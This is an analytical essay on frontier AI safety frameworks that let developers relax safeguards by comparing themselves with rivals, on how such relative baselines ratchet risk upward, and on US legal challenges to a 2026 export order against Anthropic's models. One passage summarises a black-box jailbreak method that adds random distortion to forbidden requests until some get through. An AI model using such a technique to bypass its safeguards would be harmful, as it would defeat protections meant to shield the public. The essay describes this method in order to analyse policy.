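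The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

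The last condition keeps companies bound by the clause from lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other. If two such companies have safeguards worth 90 and 80 on some scale, the first may relax to 81, but the second may not relax at all because it is already less protective. However, if a third company has safeguards worth only 20, both may relax almost to that level, and the clause does nothing about the third company.

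Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in its 2025 versions. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. It notes that some protections achieve little unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

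These clauses resemble Anthropic's argument in June, but they require more of the company. A developer that relies on OpenAI's version has to verify the claim about its rival and accept public scrutiny. In June, Anthropic published no test details that an outsider could check.

The clauses may also be changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold. The same article reported that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A company using that much extra computing for monitoring has a real incentive to ask why a competitor isn't.

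OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the Critical threshold by whether a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The definition doesn't mention rivals. The framework therefore uses an absolute test to decide when a model needs strong safeguards, but allows OpenAI to weaken them later under a relative test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the company's slowdown by citing the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's own abilities.

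### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" test

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security lets a provider do less testing of a new model if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. For example, the provider need not bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

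A model qualifies as a reference only if it was on the market before the chapter came out or has passed the code's full risk assessment, and there is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must not create a materially different route to harm, and the provider must not know of any difference in design, abilities or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk.

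The code also requires the provider to have sufficient visibility into the reference model's architecture, abilities, tendencies and safety measures. It presumes that providers have this visibility into their own models. For another developer's model, the provider needs the kind of information that competitors usually keep secret, including the model's parameters.

Anthropic could hardly have met this test in June by pointing to its rivals. It didn't have GPT-5.5's parameters. Kimi K2.7's parameters are public, but that model came out long after July 2025, so it would have needed a full assessment under the code first. Anthropic had full information about its own Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 was more capable and would have failed the comparison of scores.

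The European test and the OpenAI clause both involve comparing models, but for opposite reasons. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model, because the safeguards would then prevent less harm. A European provider may do less testing if its model is similar to a safe reference model, because its own model is then probably safe too. A rival's dangerous model would therefore not justify less testing under the European test.

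### Why compare with rivals at all

The best reason for a relative baseline is that safety teams have limited time and should spend it where they can prevent harm. Suppose a security team can fix only one of two jailbreaks this week. One gets the model to explain a flaw that free scanners already detect, and the other gets it to find flaws that no other tool can find. Fixing the first would protect almost nobody. Under a rule that didn't account for available tools, the team could rank the two equally, or put the first ahead because more people knew about it.

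Blocking ordinary help also has a downside. Anthropic argues that if many models can find a vulnerability, it is better for Fable 5 to find it too, so that its users can repair it. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to apply this marginal-risk reasoning to individual requests.

Fixed rules also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an ability that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice. If a rule written in 2021 had set its threshold at the ability to detect Log4Shell, every vulnerability scanner would now meet it.

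### Ten small steps

The main objection is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a regulator approves any model that is no more than 5% riskier than the best one already on sale. Give the starting model a risk of 100. The next model, at 105, passes. The one after that is compared with 105, so it passes at 110.25. After ten such releases the risk is

100 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 163

Each release was a small step, but the total increase is 63%, which nobody ever decided was acceptable. Having more companies makes this worse, since each can use the others' latest models as its baseline. Five companies that each release two models a year could take all ten steps in one year, and each could truthfully say that it had added very little.

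The UK institute's comparison of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had an uncertainty of about 12 percentage points either way. A regulator using a test of that size could easily pass a model without noticing that it was well above the permitted increase in risk.

The baseline for jailbreaks has risen sharply. In June, a bypass that gave the public Mythos 5's ability to break into networks would have scored high for capability gain. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same bypass would score close to zero for those tasks. Fable 5's classifiers also depend on what other models can do, since there are fewer vulnerabilities those models can't find as they improve. If Anthropic keeps to its stated aim, it will allow more and more without ever deciding to take a bigger risk.

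This isn't entirely bad, because defenders improve too, and more people have repaired the flaws that everyone can find. A 63% rise in what models can do to undefended software might produce a much smaller rise in actual break-ins, or none. But the comparison with rivals doesn't measure that, and its result would be the same if defences hadn't improved.

A jailbreak's discoverability score can rise even as its capability gain falls. CNAS describes a method that the UK institute developed in February for attacking models whose inner workings are hidden. The attacker adds random distortion to a batch of forbidden requests until some get through, adjusts the attack so that more of them do, and then gradually removes the distortion. Once such a method is public, a technique that used to take months of specialist work may take hours. That should raise the technique's discoverability score, but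 the increase makes no difference on Anthropic's scale if the capability gain has already fallen to zero.

### Ways to stop the baseline rising

A regulator can compare every new model with the same older model, cap risk regardless of what rivals sell, or compare new models only with tools that nobody can withdraw. The table shows the result of each approach for the ten releases above, using invented limits.

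| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| No more than 5% above the previous release | All ten pass, and risk reaches 163 |
| No more than 20% above the starting model | The third passes at 116, and the fourth fails at 122 |
| Never above 150 | The eighth passes at 148, and the ninth fails at 155 |
| No more than 20% above the best tool that nobody can recall, after someone publishes the weights of a model at 115 | The limit becomes 138, so the sixth passes at 134 and the seventh fails at 141 |

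A fixed reference date makes the accumulated increase visible, but it becomes less realistic every month. Eventually officials would be holding back models that add nothing to what people can already download. They could reset the date on a schedule, provided they openly decide each time how much extra risk to accept. The European code partly guards against a gradual build-up of risk, because a model released after July 2025 can't serve as a reference until it has passed a full assessment. But the code also lets providers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk, so small increases could still add up if each newly assessed model becomes the next reference.

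An absolute ceiling, like OpenAI's Critical threshold, is simpler to defend. But if a rival's model above the ceiling is already free to download, stopping the next company prevents little. A ceiling therefore works better as a trigger for stronger safeguards, staged access or closer monitoring than as an outright ban. Those measures still do some good when a rival has none, because they deny attackers one more convenient source of help.

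Counting only tools that can't be recalled addresses the problem of companies using one another's models as excuses. Officials could have restricted GPT-5.5 along with Fable 5 in June, so under this rule GPT-5.5's abilities would not have counted in Fable 5's favour. Kimi K2.7's abilities would still have counted because people already had copies of it. Amazon's finding would still have scored zero for capability gain, since Kimi produced the same results. The rule would therefore have excluded the comparison Anthropic made on the night of the order, but Anthropic's conclusion about those particular results would still have held.

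A drawback of this rule is that the developers of open-weight models, including some that no American or European regulator can reach, would set the baseline for everyone. Kimi K3.1 Pro alone would have raised the baseline for network attacks from well below Mythos 5 to roughly the same level. A regulator that uses this rule has a strong reason to examine open-weight models most carefully before release, because a mistake about one permanently changes the baseline.

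FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products, so a company can't easily call them impractical. Under a rule like this, when one firm improves its defences, regulators can expect more of the rest. The jailbreak scale has the opposite effect, because each more capable release lowers the severity rating of every other developer's failures. The standard covers only safeguards, so it can't determine how capable a model may be. It also depends on at least one company continuing to pay for good defences when its rivals don't.

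## Whether US law obliges the government to treat rivals alike

No general rule of US law requires the Commerce Department to treat similar products alike. The jailbreak scale and the European code both compare a model with its rivals, but neither binds the department, which acted in June through a letter to a single company. A company can still point to its rivals' abilities in court in several ways, though most of them are weak when the government cites national security.

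### A letter to one company

The Commerce Department can restrict exports by publishing a rule that covers everyone, or by sending one company an is-informed letter. A letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that usually precedes a rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are private and often come before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A company that receives one is therefore normally treated differently from its rivals, at least for a while.

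The letter of 12 June threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick relied on two provisions, which a law firm sets out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **15 CFR 744.22(b)** is a regulation on military intelligence. It lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in countries of concern, including China and Russia.
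- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)** is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it gives a notice to one person as an example of such a control.

Neither provision mentions what competitors sell. The first also fits the order awkwardly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

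The Commerce Department also had a tool that would have treated developers alike. Mayer Brown points out that the department could define the worrying abilities in technical terms and place them in a holding category on its control list, so that every developer would know which abilities were controlled. But officials would have needed a threshold for those abilities, and they may not have had one in June.

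### Is using a model an export?

The deemed-export rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner. The release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with a model's weights probably receives technology, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer.

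In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, so access amounts to release. According to Harvard Law Review, this is hard to reconcile with the existing rules, which don't treat object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) as a deemed export, even though people can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises a second possible reply, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon may itself be controlled technology. That might justify controlling some answers,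 but the order covered every use of both models.

The critics have the stronger argument. If they are right, Commerce had no authority to cut off most of Anthropic's users, even if no rival model was nearly as capable as Fable 5, and it couldn't have used the same legal theory against GPT-5.5 either.

The export rules treat rivals unequally when only one publishes its model, because they exempt software that its developer has published widely. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are released. An American company that released the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5 might therefore face lighter export rules than one that kept its model on guarded servers.

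### Review for arbitrary action

If a federal agency treats a company worse than its rivals, the company would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. In *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called treating like cases alike a fundamental norm of administrative procedure. An agency that makes an exception for one company must either make it for similar companies or point to a relevant difference.

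Anthropic would have had a good case under that standard. Commerce would have had to explain how Fable 5 differed from GPT-5.5, and a court would have looked for the explanation in the department's records from June, because agencies can't defend a decision with reasons they think of later. The letter gave no reasons, which would have weakened Commerce's defense. Commerce might still have won if those records showed that officials were worried about Mythos-level abilities, since Anthropic itself ranked Mythos 5 first.

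Congress has largely prevented companies from challenging export restrictions in court as arbitrary. Section 4821 of the export statute exempts officials' actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, including the rule against arbitrary action. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers under the statute.

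Courts read the second exception narrowly. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang asked the D.C. Circuit to block its listing on an export blacklist. The court required the company to show that officials had violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition, and the company failed. The export statute does not clearly forbid the department to restrict one AI model and leave a similar one unrestricted.

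### A class of one

Equal-protection cases usually involve groups, such as races or sexes, but in *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed a claim by one homeowner. When Grace Olech asked her village to connect her home to the water supply, it demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of her land, although it had required only 15 feet from other owners. The Court held that a "class of one" can sue if officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis. Olech didn't have to prove ill will. The same principle binds the federal government through the Fifth Amendment.

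Anthropic's fairness complaint has the same form, with GPT-5.5 in place of the neighbours. But *Olech* was an easy case because the usual standard, 15 feet, was clear, and anyone could measure how far the village had departed from it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the class-of-one doctrine in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008). A state employee said her superiors had forced her out for arbitrary and malicious reasons. The Court held that public employees can't bring class-of-one claims, because some decisions inherently depend on individual judgment. It gave the example of a traffic officer who can't stop every speeding driver on a busy road. A driver who gets a ticket has no claim merely because others weren't stopped.

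*Engquist* concerned the government as an employer, whereas Commerce was acting as a regulator. Judge Rita Lin cited *Engquist* for a related distinction in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided part of Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. But some lower courts have applied the traffic-officer reasoning outside employment, and it suits an is-informed letter fairly well, because deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable" is more like choosing which speeding driver to stop than applying a 15-foot rule.

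A class-of-one claim would very probably fail. Even without *Engquist*, Anthropic would have to show that officials had no rational basis for treating it differently, and courts usually accept any reason that officials could plausibly have had. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the Amazon report would probably be enough, since officials had no similar report about OpenAI's model. Comparing Mythos 5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber would help Anthropic more, but officials could cite their doubts about its choice of customers.

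### When the government leaves similar threats alone

Lawyers call a measure "underinclusive" if it restricts one source of a danger but not others. Two companies made that objection to national-security measures in the last decade, and both lost.

In 2017 Congress barred federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. Kaspersky argued that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial, which the Constitution forbids. It objected that Congress had left alone other companies with similar exposure to Russia. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the ban protected federal computers and was not a punishment. The court found that Congress had enough evidence to treat Kaspersky as the most urgent threat and didn't have to deal with every comparable company at once.

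*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) concerned a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. TikTok argued that other apps also collect large amounts of personal data. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected free speech but upheld it. It said the government need not solve a whole problem "in one fell swoop", and that TikTok's size, sensitive data and exposure to Chinese control justified special treatment. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

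| | Kaspersky | TikTok | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who singled out the company | Congress, by statute | Congress, by statute | The Commerce Secretary, by letter |
| The company | Russian | Chinese-owned | American |
| The danger | Russian intrusion into federal computers | Chinese access to data on 170 million US users | Diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| What the company stood to lose | Its federal customers | The US market, unless its owner sold the app | In practice, all users of Fable 5 for 18 days, and all users of Mythos 5 for two weeks, until selected US organisations could use it again |

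In Anthropic's case, too, a court is unlikely to strike down a security measure just because a similar product stays on sale, and the government may start with the threat it considers most urgent.

The facts are less alike. In both earlier cases, the company stood out for its exposure to a hostile government, which anyone could read about in the public record. The Supreme Court decided *TikTok* without considering the secret evidence the government had submitted. In June, Mythos 5's abilities were supposed to set Anthropic apart, but Commerce published no evidence that they did. The ban on bills of attainder also would not help Anthropic, because it limits legislatures and the letter came from the executive branch.

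Underinclusiveness has occasionally helped to defeat a law. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had not restricted violent cartoons, and the Court thought this raised serious doubts about whether it was really pursuing the aim it claimed. On that reasoning, the government's failure to restrict rivals is evidence that its official reason is false, and plaintiffs who claim retaliation make the same argument.

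### What the statute tells officials to weigh

The export statute does require officials to consider rival technology in one situation. Before Commerce controls an emerging technology under section 4817, officials must identify it through an interagency process that includes a period for public comment. In doing so, they must consider how the technology is developing in foreign countries, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

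Those factors resemble the effectiveness argument, but they cover only some rivals. Kimi K2.7 is a foreign development and bears on whether a control would work. GPT-5.5 is American, so it falls outside the first factor, much as it fails the foreign-availability test. The factors also do not dictate a result, so officials who considered Kimi K2.7 and still restricted Fable 5 would have complied.

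A company would do better to argue that officials skipped the process. Section 4817(b)(1) covers technology that officials have identified through that process, and nothing public shows that they had identified Fable 5 or similar models. Failing to do so would be a serious defect if Lutnick's letter rested on that provision alone. The department can instead rely on 744.22, which requires no such process, but it then has to explain why a rule about military intelligence in certain countries justified a worldwide order.

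The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June also pressed this point, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process, and what authority it had to bypass that process. They asked what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing between models, who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce would make a rule with public comment if it meant to apply the control generally. The letter had no legal force, and the department did not have to answer by the 26 June deadline it set.

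Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler confirmed at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place, and said the law didn't require one, S&P Global reported. He said is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the process the Commerce Department uses for licence applications, in which the State, Defense and Energy departments take part.

Kessler answered a narrower question than the four members had asked. He was comparing letters with licence applications, and he may well be right about that comparison. The members had asked about the process for identifying an emerging technology. Section 4817 requires that process whatever form the later control takes.

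He also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI did such assessments. If CAISI compared Fable 5 with its rivals before the order, that evidence would matter a great deal in court, but the department has published no such comparison.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly reached companies through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. A company that cooperates to avoid those tools has given up its best chance to ask a court whether the bureau may single it out.

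### The Legion suit

The first reported lawsuit against the order came from a customer, the American legal-technology company Legion LegalTech. It sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5, which it said it had a contractual right to.

Legion LegalTech's main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company also disputed that remote access to a model is a release of technology, and argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from some controls. None of these arguments depends on what GPT-5.5 can do. This approach made sense for a customer, which can say that it lost a product but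 can hardly claim that the government favoured its rivals.

The government lifted the controls a week later, and Bove reported that Lutnick confirmed the change in a post on X. No ruling in the case appears to have followed, so the legal questions behind the June order remain open. The court may have nothing left to decide, because federal courts generally don't rule on orders that no longer affect anyone. Legion could answer that the government might reimpose the controls. Courts sometimes accept that argument, especially when a measure ends before a lawsuit can reach judgment, and Kessler's remark about tools would help Legion make it.

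### Rivals as evidence of motive

Anthropic has had its main success with the parity argument in its litigation over the Pentagon's supply-chain label. That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts.

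In a First Amendment retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The Pentagon's original risk assessment had relied on the idea that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them. During the case, the government backed away from this claim and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. That left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic, and in its memo the Pentagon blamed its loss of trust on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

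This parity argument works by elimination. If the company's product is no more dangerous than its rivals', the danger can't explain why the government acted against that company alone. The judge then looked for what set Anthropic apart and found its public criticism.

The judge had plenty of other evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance". Days before the label, he had threatened to use a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. The day after the Pentagon finalised the label, the official who had written the risk memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The judge also found the label arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 would block that claim in an export case.

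On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse some national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Under that reasoning, a company's conduct can distinguish it from its rivals even if their technology is the same. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

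On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

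### The strongest legal form of the argument

A company in Anthropic's position would do best to offer its rivals' abilities as evidence of retaliation. A retaliation claim rests on the Constitution, so the exemption in section 4821 doesn't block it. The rivals need only be similar enough to make the government's stated reason hard to believe, whereas a class-of-one claim would require them to be nearly identical. Other evidence of motive can also make up for an imperfect match.

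A retaliation claim against the June order would still be weaker than the one Judge Lin accepted. She distinguished an earlier Ninth Circuit case, in which hostile remarks in talking points didn't invalidate an executive order that had a legitimate security basis and no retaliatory language of its own. Lutnick's letter looks more like that order than like the Pentagon's label. Hegseth celebrated the export controls, writing of the decision to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", but he didn't issue them. Officials could also point to Amazon's warning, which had nothing to do with Anthropic's criticism of the government.

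The government has made no concession about hacking like the one it made about "black box" models. Officials maintain that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than its rivals, and Anthropic's own launch material supports that claim. The company's lawyers would therefore do better to compare Mythos 5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber, rather than Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, and to demand any assessment CAISI made before 12 June. If officials knew that the two restricted models were about equally capable and acted against only one, they would need to show that their doubts about Anthropic's security were real and came before the order.

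The claim would also have been easier to make on 15 June than it is now. Rozenshtein wrote that day that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Ten days later, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. The government's lawyers could cite that request to argue that officials would have restricted Mythos 5 no matter who had made it.
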